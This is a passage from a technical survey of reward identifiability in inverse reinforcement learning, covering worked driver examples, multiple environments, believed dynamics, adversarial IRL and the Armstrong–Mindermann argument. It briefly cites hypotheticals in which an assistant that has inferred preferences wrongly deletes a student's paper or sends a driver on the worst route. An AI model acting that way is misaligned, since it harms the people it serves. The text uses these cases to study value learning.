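The commonest remedy is to allow only rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features. For the driver this already excludes the logarithm of the policy, but it leaves one equation for two weights:

c − m = ln(4)/3 = 0.46

where m is the cost of a minute and c the cost of a turn. A different kind of choice can supply the second equation. Suppose that the motorway and the back road meet again near the office, and that the driver then comes to another junction. One way on takes 5 minutes longer than the other but has one turn fewer, and the driver chooses it on 30% of trips. The longer way's value is higher by c − 5m, so

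c − 5m = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

Subtracting this from the first equation gives 4m = 1.31. The penalty is therefore about 0.33 for a minute and 0.79 for a turn, which makes a turn as bad as about 2.4 minutes. An observer who had seen only the first junction and assumed a penalty of exactly 1 per minute would have put a turn at about 1.5 minutes. With 100 recorded trips through each junction, the typical error in the 2.4-minute estimate is about 0.3, so the data would rule out 1.5 fairly clearly. The new weights also settle the question about roadworks, predicting that the driver would take the motorway on 44% of trips.

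The second junction helps because the ratio of minutes to turns is different there. At the first junction, one road saves three minutes but adds three turns. At the second, one road saves five minutes but adds only one turn. A junction where one road saved two minutes but added two turns would have given the first equation again.

This calculation assumes that a minute is equally bad at both junctions. If the observer allowed each junction its own weights, there would be four unknowns and two equations. The calculation also assumes that the driver is equally consistent at both. If the driver's temperature were twice as high at the second junction as at the first, the same trips would mean that a turn is as bad as 1.9 minutes, or 3.1 minutes if it were half as high.

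*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether observations in two environments identify the weights on a given list of features. The test is easier to pass with fewer features, but passing doesn't help if the list omits something the demonstrator cares about.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

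Another remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the demonstrator's current state, not their action. Most shaped rewards violate this assumption because the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, which usually depends on the action. This leaves only the true reward, apart from an added constant, unless a non-constant Φ also produces a reward that depends only on the current state.

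Kang shows that softmax behaviour fails to reveal a potential exactly when the average potential of the next state is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes. The reward is therefore identifiable, up to a constant, when every such potential has the same value in all states.

Some ordinary situations fail this condition. Suppose a courier must return to a depot after every delivery. The courier can choose which customer to visit, but every second stop is a depot regardless. Adding γ to the reward for every depot and subtracting 1 from the reward for every customer therefore doesn't change which routes are best. As a result, nobody could tell from the courier's routes whether the courier finds depots pleasant.

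Kim and colleagues found a related condition in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, the graph of possible moves must be *coverable* and *aperiodic*, meaning roughly that the demonstrator can reach every state and doesn't have to return to it at fixed intervals. The courier's graph is not aperiodic.

The assumption is natural for someone crossing a grid towards a goal, but less so for a driver who dislikes braking hard. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely satisfy it. Adversarial methods that try to remove shaping also depend on it.

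### An action with a known reward

Economists usually take a different route. They assume that in every state there is one action whose reward the observer already knows. This supplies one number per state, which is exactly what the policy leaves out. Kang sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their values.
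2. In each state, the known reward and the probability of the known action give an equation that links the state's value to the values of the states that may follow. Solving these equations together gives the value of every state.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from the value of each action gives its reward.

In this example, a story has two episodes, one per evening, and the discount factor is 1. Each evening the reader can read the next episode or give up for good. The reader starts the first episode with probability 0.5 and, after finishing it, reads the second with probability 0.5. The observer assumes that giving up has a reward of zero.

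On the second evening the two actions are equally likely, so reading has the same value as giving up, which is 0, and the second episode's reward is 0. The soft value of reaching the second evening is therefore log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69. On the first evening, reading must also have a total value of 0. The chance to continue contributes 0.69, so the first episode's own reward is −0.69. The reader is equally likely to read either episode, but reads the first one mainly to reach the second.

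Suppose that the observer is wrong, and that giving up halfway has a reward of −1 because the reader keeps wondering how the story ends. The second episode then has a reward of −1, the soft value of reaching it is −0.31, and the first episode has a reward of 0.31. The reader now enjoys the first episode and finishes the story to stop wondering how it ends. Both accounts fit the behaviour perfectly. But if the publisher releases the first episode as a complete story, the reader will start it 33% of the time under the first account and 58% under the second.

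Rawat and Rust make the same general point, calling the assumption "far from innocuous". How credible it is depends on the case. They describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialised fiction online. Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving a story for good to zero, then used the inferred rewards to compare ways of charging for episodes. They found that leaving the weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones would keep people reading and raise revenue. A reader's lingering curiosity could distort this forecast, as it does in the example.

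Van der Laan and colleagues extend the method to cases where the observer knows only an average of the rewards. For instance, the observer may require the rewards of all the actions in each state to average zero. They prove that any rule of this kind picks out exactly one of the rewards that fit the behaviour. But if the observer chose the rule for convenience, that reward may not be the demonstrator's.

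### More than one environment

A change in the environment can serve the same purpose as a known reward. If the publisher released the first episode on its own, the observer could tell which account was right from the share of people who started it. A second reader with the same tastes but a discount factor of zero would also help, because this reader would judge the first episode only on its own merits.

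Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different transition models, or two different discount factors under suitable conditions, can identify a reward up to a constant. Every reward that fits the first environment has the form given earlier, with unknown values v₁, and every reward that fits the second has the same form with unknown values v₂. If the demonstrator has one reward in both, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

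log π₁ + v₁ − γ₁T₁v₁ = log π₂ + v₂ − γ₂T₂v₂

With 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stack's *rank*, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the 100-state example, the rank has to be 199. In practice the observer has to estimate the transition models, and a tiny error can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also derived a version of the test for estimated models.

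If the two environments differ only in the discount factor, the condition is the same as for rewards that depend only on the state. The demonstrator's actions must be able to affect every score on states, except a constant one.

Many real problems include a variable that changes by itself, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues proved that when the state includes such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. A driver who loves sunshine drives the same way as one who is indifferent to it, because driving doesn't change the weather. Not knowing the driver's preference is harmless as long as the weather stays out of the driver's control, but it would matter if someone used the reward to predict where the driver would like to live.

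The observer could also have worked out the driver's two weights from a second environment. Suppose the roadworks had gone ahead, and the driver had taken the motorway on 44% of trips. The motorway's value minus the other route's would then be 3c − 8m = ln(0.44/0.56), which gives the same weights as the equation from the second junction, apart from rounding. The observer would have to assume that the driver knew about the roadworks and had the same priorities as before.

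Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits the observed environments will produce the optimal policy in a new one, even if the reward itself stays ambiguous.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When several rewards still fit the behaviour, the observer can prefer the simplest. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards was an early version of this. Shehab and colleagues apply the idea to demonstrators whose rewards change over time, such as an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. One of their algorithms finds the reward that fits the behaviour and changes the fewest times. Another looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, and estimates both the features and their weights.

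They tested the first algorithm in a grid of 25 squares, with rewards that changed five times in 50 steps. Given the demonstrator's exact policy, it found all five changes. From recordings it needed a huge number to do the same:

| Recorded trajectories | Changes found, on average (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, more rewards fit within the margin of error, and the simplest of them changes fewer times than the demonstrator's true reward. Choosing the simplest reward can therefore make the demonstrator's weights look steady when they actually change.

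For the second algorithm, Shehab and colleagues inferred rewards in the open grid and then planned with them in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. They scored each resulting policy by how well it predicted the demonstrator's new behaviour. Higher scores are better, and the true reward's score is the benchmark.

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
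|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Shehab and colleagues' reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum entropy with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The simplest reward carried over almost perfectly, but the test suited it because the true reward combined just two features, for home and for water. The maximum entropy method wrongly assumed that the reward never changes. The earlier method for changing rewards correctly assumed that the weights drift at random, but its reward still carried over less well than the simplest one. In the grid with barriers, planning with the reward from either of these two methods predicted the demonstrator's behaviour worse than assuming that it had not changed.

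An observer can also keep every reward that fits the behaviour and consider what would go wrong under each. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance an application can lose because the reward is ambiguous, and choose the answer that does best in the worst case. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this approach to assess which of two policies the demonstrator would prefer, and they prove limits on the data and computation it needs.

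Suppose a navigation program has data from only the first junction and has to recommend a road during the roadworks. Its only information about the driver's priorities is that c − m is 0.46 and that the penalty per minute is between 0.1 and 1. If the penalty is 0.1, the motorway is better by 0.89. If it is 1, the back road is better by 3.61. Recommending the back road can therefore lose at most 0.89, while recommending the motorway can lose 3.61, so a program that minimises its largest possible loss recommends the back road. This recommendation still depends on the range assumed for the penalty. If the penalty were known to be at most 0.3, the same rule would recommend the motorway.

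## Whose transition model is used, and what happens if it is wrong

The observer who watched the driver take the motorway used a jam probability of 0.2 to infer how much weight the driver gives to a turn. That number could be the actual frequency of jams, the observer's estimate of it, or the driver's estimate. The classic method assumes that all three are the same. But only the driver's estimate explains the choice, because the driver had to choose a road before seeing the traffic.

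Suppose a minute costs 1, a turn costs c, and the driver believes that the probability of a jam is p. The driver then expects the motorway to take 15 + 25p minutes with one turn. The back road takes 17 minutes with four turns, so taking the motorway implies that

−(15 + 25p) − c ≥ −17 − 4c, which means c ≥ (25p − 2)/3.

| Jam probability the driver believes in | Least cost of a turn, in minutes |
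|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 |
| 0.6 | 4.33 |

If the driver believes that the probability of a jam is 0.4, the choice implies that they give each turn a weight of at least 2.67 minutes. An observer who assumes a probability of 0.2 would calculate a minimum of 1 minute, and so would not rule out a weight of 1.5 minutes, even though this driver would have taken the back road with that weight.

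The error is worse if the driver is new to the area and has never heard of the jams. This driver would take the motorway even if they weighted a turn as equal to only half a minute of travel, but an observer who uses 0.2 would conclude that the weight is at least one minute. Suppose the driver then hears the true jam probability on the radio. The observer predicts no change, but the driver, whose weights are the same as before, switches to the back road, which now has a weighted total of 19 against 20.5 for the motorway.

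A navigation program that recommends roads to this driver therefore needs two transition models. It needs the driver's beliefs to infer the weights, and the true jam probability to choose a road using those weights.

A softmax choice model doesn't remove the problem, because it allows only for random mistakes. A driver with a false belief makes the same mistake every day, and the observer will take it for a preference.

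Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is easier to accept for someone who has driven to the same office for ten years than for someone who moved house last week. Without it, the observer must also infer the transition model the person believes in. In the earlier example with 100 states and four actions, this adds 39,600 unknown probabilities, when the policy already provided too few numbers to determine the rewards.

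### Inferring the reward and the transition model together

One approach is to infer everything from the same recordings. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set up the problem with three unknowns: the demonstrator's reward, the demonstrator's beliefs, and the true transition model. The observer supplies the recorded trajectories, the features, the discount factor, and a formula with adjustable parameters for each transition model. The algorithm then looks for the parameters that make the recordings most probable. Apart from the starting state, the logarithm of that probability is

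Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The left-hand sum covers the demonstrator's actions and depends on the weights and the demonstrator's beliefs, while the right-hand sum covers the states that followed and depends only on the true transition model.

The algorithm starts with a rough transition model, estimated by counting the recorded transitions. It solves the soft Bellman equations under the current parameters to get the probability of each action. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect those probabilities, moves all the parameters in the direction that makes the recordings more probable, and repeats.

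Actions can reveal something about transitions that nobody recorded. Suppose hikers always walk around a forest instead of taking a short cut through it. The recordings contain no steps inside the forest, so counting says nothing about how easy it is to get lost there. But the detour suggests that the short cut often goes wrong. (It might also mean that the hikers dislike trees.)

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated journey across a satellite image divided into squares. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went to one side. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3. The reward had two features, the brightness of the square and whether it was the goal, each with a weight of 6. The algorithm had to estimate both weights and 45 parameters of the transition model.

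The method predicted new demonstrations better than maximum causal entropy did with a transition model estimated by counting, and needed far fewer recordings to do well. Its transition model was also more accurate. When the researchers applied the inferred reward and transition model to a second satellite image, the resulting policy again predicted the demonstrator better.

To separate beliefs from the reward, they assumed that the demonstrator knew the true transition model, so the recorded outcomes also help to estimate the beliefs. The same two weights had to explain behaviour everywhere on the map, which made it harder to explain each detour by a special dislike of the forest. But because the simulated demonstrator had no false beliefs, the experiment didn't test whether the method can detect one. If the observer drops the assumption, the recorded outcomes no longer provide evidence about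 the beliefs, and different combinations of weights and beliefs can explain the same behaviour, as in the table of jam probabilities.

### Inferring beliefs from tasks with a known goal

A safer way to separate the two is to watch the demonstrator make a choice for which the reward is already known. Suppose the back road is closed for a day, and the driver must choose between the motorway and a new road that takes 22 minutes. Both have one turn, so only the expected time matters. If the driver takes the new road, they must expect the motorway to take at least 22 minutes, which means p is at least 0.28. The observer can then conclude from the original choice that avoiding a turn is worth at least (25 × 0.28 − 2)/3 = 1.67 minutes to the driver. This works if the driver had the same belief on both days.

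In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this idea into a general method. The observer needs recordings of the demonstrator on several training tasks, the reward for each task, and the true transition model. The method assumes that the demonstrator chooses actions by a softmax rule and would do nearly as well as possible if the world worked the way they believe it does. It also assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs are the same in every task and don't change over time.

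For each training task i, the algorithm fits a value Qᵢ(s, a) for every action. It also fits a single believed transition model, B(s′ | s, a), which all the tasks share. The fitted values should make the recorded actions probable, and they should also agree with the known rewards and the believed transition model. To measure any disagreement, the algorithm calculates the gap in the soft Bellman equation:

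δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ B(s′ | s, a)(Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′))

It then minimises

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

where ρ sets how heavily the gaps count. Once the algorithm has found B, the observer can use it in place of the true transition model and infer the demonstrator's reward on new tasks in the usual way.

A single training task with a known reward may not be enough to identify the demonstrator's transition model. If someone is always trying to reach the same square, the observer can explain every action by assuming they believe all actions lead there. Several tasks with different goals rule out this explanation. The observer can also assume that the demonstrator only expects outcomes that some action could really produce. In the experiments, this assumption often helped when the demonstrator's error was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the error changed from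 place to place.

The experiments began with a grid of 49 squares and a simulated user who had mixed up the four direction buttons. The user might press a button expecting to go left and go down instead. An algorithm that assumed the user understood the buttons failed to learn the right rewards. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the user's beliefs about the buttons, as inferred from the training tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant of Herman and colleagues' method that inferred rewards and beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

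In another simulation, the user steered an object as if it had no inertia, so it kept overshooting its target. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed the buttons set the object's speed, when they really set its acceleration.

In the last experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers knew the goal because they had explained it to the players. They drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and looked for the ones under which the players' actions made the most sense. The best explanation was that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, which would also make its forces weaker.

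They then used the inferred beliefs to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a button, a program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would come closest to taking it there. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and the crash rate fell significantly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the players' average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

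This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. A person with slow reactions might play the same way while knowing exactly how fast the game runs. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The researchers used only simulated users to test whether the inferred model improves estimates of an unknown reward.

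Rafferty and colleagues, whose work Reddy and colleagues describe, also used known goals. They inferred students' mistaken beliefs from how they played educational games, and used the results to give personalised hints. Their method could choose only from a list of possible mistakes the researchers had written in advance.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

In professional tennis, the reward is known even outside a laboratory, because a server wants to win the game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then used the direction of each serve to infer what servers believe about their chances.

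A tennis server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are the probability that each serve lands in and the probability of winning the rally if it does. Both may depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves, since players may find it easier to repeat a recent movement. This gives 298 states and 1,788 probabilities for each pair of players, but the data typically covered only 100 to 200 service games per pair. Anderson and colleagues therefore described the probabilities with a 32-parameter formula.

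They fitted three models of the server, in which the server plans for the whole game, only the current point, or only the current serve. For each model, they looked for the beliefs that best fitted both the serve directions and the recorded results. They also estimated the true probabilities from the results alone, without assuming that servers choose well.

The table gives the percentage of service games won for some of the pairs on hard courts. The two middle columns show the percentage the server should expect to win according to the inferred beliefs. The last column shows the percentage the best serving strategy would win under the estimated true probabilities, if the receiver didn't adapt.

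| Server and receiver | Actually won | Beliefs, if planning for the game | Beliefs, if planning for the point | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 72% | 87% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 71% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 85% | 94% |

An observer who assumes that Nadal plans for the whole game must conclude that he is very pessimistic about serving to Federer. The pessimism disappears if the observer assumes that he plans only for the point. The inferred beliefs therefore depend on the assumed look-ahead, even when the reward is known. The shorter horizons generally fitted the data better. Of the ten pairs, planning for the point fitted best in four, planning for the serve in three, and planning for the game in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves that did not assume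 good choices fitted better than all three.

The inferred beliefs make the three directions look almost equally good, which would explain why players mix them. The estimated true probabilities differ more, so the players could win more often by favouring the better direction at each moment. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players mostly choose well given their beliefs, but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths. They checked that the gains didn't come only from errors in the estimated probabilities by testing the strategies against many slightly different sets of probabilities.

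Other evidence suggests that the players choose better than this. If a server and receiver are both playing as well as possible against each other, every direction the server uses should win equally often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Women's win rates were somewhat further from it, and higher-ranked players fit it better than lower-ranked ones. Anderson and colleagues also usually found no significant differences in win rate between directions when they ignored the previous serves. Their case that players hold false beliefs therefore depends heavily on their account of how one serve affects the next.

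### Using recorded transitions in place of a model

Often the observer has no transition model. A model for a person reading a serial, for example, would have to give the probability of every possible next chapter. Some methods avoid this by using the recorded transitions directly. If 1,000 recorded motorway trips, 200 of them with a jam, take an average of 20 minutes, the observer can use that average without estimating the probability of a jam.

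Averaging whole trips is wasteful when each trip has many steps, because few recordings follow exactly the same course. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, borrowed a solution from reinforcement learning. The expected feature totals of an action are the features collected now plus the discounted totals expected from the next step:

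μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[μ(s′, a′)]

The observer can therefore learn from single steps. Suppose only three recorded drivers from one town met a jam, but 300 drivers from elsewhere went through the same jam. The observer can use all 303 recordings to estimate what follows the jam, and that estimate improves the totals for the town.

With many states, the observer can't store a separate total for each one. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore approximate each feature's total as a weighted sum of chosen functions b(s, a), such as the distance to the destination and its square. They find the coefficients k from

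k = [average of b(b − γb′)ᵀ]⁻¹ × [average of bφ]

where b′ holds the same functions at the next recorded state and action, and the averages run over all the recorded steps. With 20 functions this means solving 20 equations, however many states there are. The observer does the same for the term that represents randomness in people's choices, and then finds the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

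If the states are discrete and each state-action pair has its own function, the result is the same as with Hotz and Miller's method, which estimates the transition model first. With continuous states, errors in the estimated totals can distort the weights, so Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction.

The choice of functions still matters, because a poor set can't represent the true totals. In the version published in 2025, as Rawat and Rust describe it, Adusumilli and Eckardt also give a slower method that replaces the fixed functions with a series of prediction problems and can handle states with many measurements. They note that an observer who knows the right formula for the transition model should use it, because it makes the estimates more precise. That advantage shrinks as the formula becomes more flexible and has more parameters to estimate.

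Neural networks can replace the chosen functions, but minimizing squared error can then make the estimated values less accurate. Suppose an algorithm predicts the value of what follows when a driver joins the motorway. If each minute counts as −1 and we ignore turns, the next state is worth −15 on the 80% of trips without a jam and −40 on the 20% with one, so the correct prediction is the average, −20. The squared errors are 25 and 400, which average 100 across all trips. An algorithm that can adjust all the values at once could reduce this to 36 by changing the value with a jam to −30, even though that describes the driver less accurately.

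Kang traces this to squaring an error computed from a single recorded next state. The average squared error is then the squared error in Bellman's equation plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. GLADIUS, the method by Kang and colleagues (2025), corrects for this with a second neural network that predicts the average value of the next state. The spread of the recorded values around that prediction gives the variance to subtract. In the example, subtracting 100 leaves an error of zero for the correct values, so changing the value of a jam cannot reduce the error. According to Rawat and Rust, the convergence proof for GLADIUS was the first for a method of this kind, and it assumes that the two networks can represent the true values.

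With these methods, the observer doesn't have to specify a transition model, but the methods still assume that the demonstrator's expectations match the recorded outcomes. If a driver made all 1,000 motorway trips on their first visits to the area, without knowing about the jams, the recorded trips would still average 20 minutes, and the observer would again conclude that the driver dislikes a turn at least as much as an extra minute of driving.

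### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial methods learn from trial and error as well as from recordings. They train a policy to imitate the demonstrator and a second program, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The policy's reward is higher when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences. The observer doesn't need to write down a transition model, but does need a real environment or a simulator to run the policy in.

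In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced a version for imitation called generative adversarial imitation learning. Its best discriminator compares how often the demonstrator and the policy take each action in each state. If the demonstrator takes an action in a state three times as often as the policy, the discriminator gives a probability of 3/4 that the behaviour is the demonstrator's. Rawat and Rust point out that these frequencies depend on the transition model, so a reward based on them may stop working when the environment changes.

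Fu and colleagues (2018) changed the discriminator so that it would produce a reward that carries over. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, it calculates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

and f has a particular form:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

One neural network learns g, which is meant to be the reward, and another learns h, a potential as in potential shaping. After training, the observer keeps g and discards h.

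When the policy matches the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so D is 1/2 for every step. The formula for D then requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s), which means that f is the logarithm of the policy. This is the trivial reward that fits any behaviour without look-ahead. For a demonstrator who follows softmax choice, and whose actions each have only one possible outcome,

log π(a | s) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

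This has the same form as f, with the true reward in place of g and the soft value in place of h. Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, g recovers the reward and h recovers the value, apart from constants.

The conditions are narrow. Both the reward and g must depend only on the state. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal the logarithm of the policy while h was zero everywhere, and the discriminator would work just as well. The states must also be connected in a way that rules out cases like the courier who returns to a depot after every delivery, where more than one split is possible.

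Each action must also have a single outcome. The driver in the motorway example takes the motorway on 80% of trips, so f for that choice has to be log 0.8 = −0.22 whether or not there is a jam. Only h(s′) can differ between the two outcomes, so h must give a jam and a clear road the same score. But a jam has a much lower value than a clear road, so h can't equal the value, and g is distorted. Rawat and Rust describe the split as approximate when outcomes are random or the reward can depend on actions.

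Fu and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward for a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, and then disabled two of its legs. With that reward, the ant learned to crawl. The imitation policy from Ho and Ermon's method failed the same test, having learned only how to move with four legs. The test shows that the reward was still useful after a large change in the transition model, but not that it was exactly right, since many rewards might favour crawling over standing still.

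Economists who want to predict how people will respond to a new price need more than a useful reward. Lee and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to study serialised fiction, but readers' rewards depended on whether they read or stopped, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Rawat and Rust explain that the known reward for leaving a story helped. Lee and colleagues also set the potential after leaving to zero, and together these two assumptions fixed the split between the reward g and the potential h. Neural networks could then take the text of each chapter as input, so the researchers didn't have to model what readers expected the next chapter to contain. They used the chapters that actually followed in place of those expectations. If readers kept going because they wrongly expected the story to improve, the method would tend to explain their choice by the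 reward from the chapters they were already reading.

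## When the demonstrator does not choose well

A driver may know exactly how often the motorway jams and still take the wrong road. Softmax choice allows for such errors if they are random. For a driver who is better off on the motorway, random slips lower the motorway's share of trips, but never below half. Suppose, however, that the back road suited this driver's old job, and that out of habit the driver still takes it on 70% of trips. An observer who assumes softmax choice calculates

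3(c − m) = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

where m is the cost of a minute and c the cost of a turn. This puts c below m by 0.28, so the driver seems to mind a turn less than a minute. More trips would only make the observer surer of this.

Short planning horizons can also mislead an observer. A van owner who never thinks more than a month ahead will skip services, and an observer who assumes a longer horizon will conclude that the owner doesn't mind repairs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

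The right correction depends on the kind of error. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take, as people tend to do. An observer who assumed that the student overvalues the present might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues would not want an assistant to act on that inference by deleting the paper so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

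### Can behaviour alone separate error from preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn a person's errors and preferences together without further assumptions, however much behaviour the observer sees. They call whatever turns a person's reward into a policy the *planner*, which includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. If the planner is p and the reward is R, the policy is p(R). They suppose the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, and only has to split the policy into p and R.

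The first premise is that behaviour determines only the combination of a person's reward and their planner, which turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

The second premise is that absurd combinations fit as well as sensible ones. All of these explain a driver who takes the motorway:

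| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
| Few minutes and few turns | Picks the best road |
| Many minutes and many turns | Picks the worst road |
| Nothing | Takes the motorway regardless |
| To do whatever the driver in fact does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid whatever the driver in fact does | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

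An assistant that believed the second row would send the driver on the longest and most winding route. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The third premise is that simplicity doesn't single out the right explanation here, although scientists often reject absurd explanations for being needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as any combination can be. The second row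 comes from reversing two signs in the first, so it is about as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person would be much more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for chocolate, wine and everything else, and do the same for every other bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is a conjecture.

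The first premise is true only because it allows any planner. Shah and colleagues point out that requiring the person to plan in the same way across similar tasks would not rule out the second row, because someone could pick the worst option under the opposite reward in every task.

The second premise doesn't necessarily fail in a new city, even though a driver who wants nothing and takes the motorway regardless would seem to have no habit to follow there. The policy covers every state, and the state can include the city. The shortest program for the policy may well be one that adds up minutes and turns. The planner in the third row can contain that whole program and make the same predictions as the first row, with a reward of zero. Asking the driver doesn't settle the matter either, because answering is also behaviour, and the same five explanations apply to it.

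The third premise depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible combination could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but they concede that how to define one is an open problem. They also considered other measures of complexity. Counting running time doesn't rule out the third row, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Penalising only the planner or only the reward fails because one of the two is trivial in each of the last three rows.

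The conjecture about complexity is the weakest step in the argument, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible combination were among the simplest, simplicity could not reliably distinguish it from its mirror image in the second row.

The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Assuming that the driver does better than chance rules out every absurd row except the fourth, and limiting the features to minutes and turns rules out the fourth too. Few people would dispute either assumption for a driver. The smoker is harder because people disagree about whether daily smoking is a mistake.

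Evidence about the decision-maker's internal workings can also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know that the variables mean what their names suggest. If Alice were human, the observer would have to work out what the patterns in her brain represent.

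### How wrong can the model of choice be?

In practice, most observers assume a particular rule of choice and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each common rule can tolerate, given unlimited data. They required the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, to rank all policies in the same order.

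| Rule the observer assumes | When the best policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | Only if the rule is exactly true | Not guaranteed even if the rule is true |
| Softmax choice, with perfect choices expected later | If the best action is still the most frequent one in every state | If only the temperature is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the temperature is wrong |

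The driver with the old habit fails the condition for softmax choice, because the better road is not the more frequent one. A driver who picks the worse road on 20% of trips at every junction, however much is at stake, meets it. Suppose that this driver finds a turn as bad as 1.5 minutes. The driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips. At a second junction, where one way takes five minutes longer but has one turn fewer, the driver takes the longer way on 20% of trips. An observer who assumes softmax choice solves

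3(c − m) = 1.39 and c − 5m = −1.39

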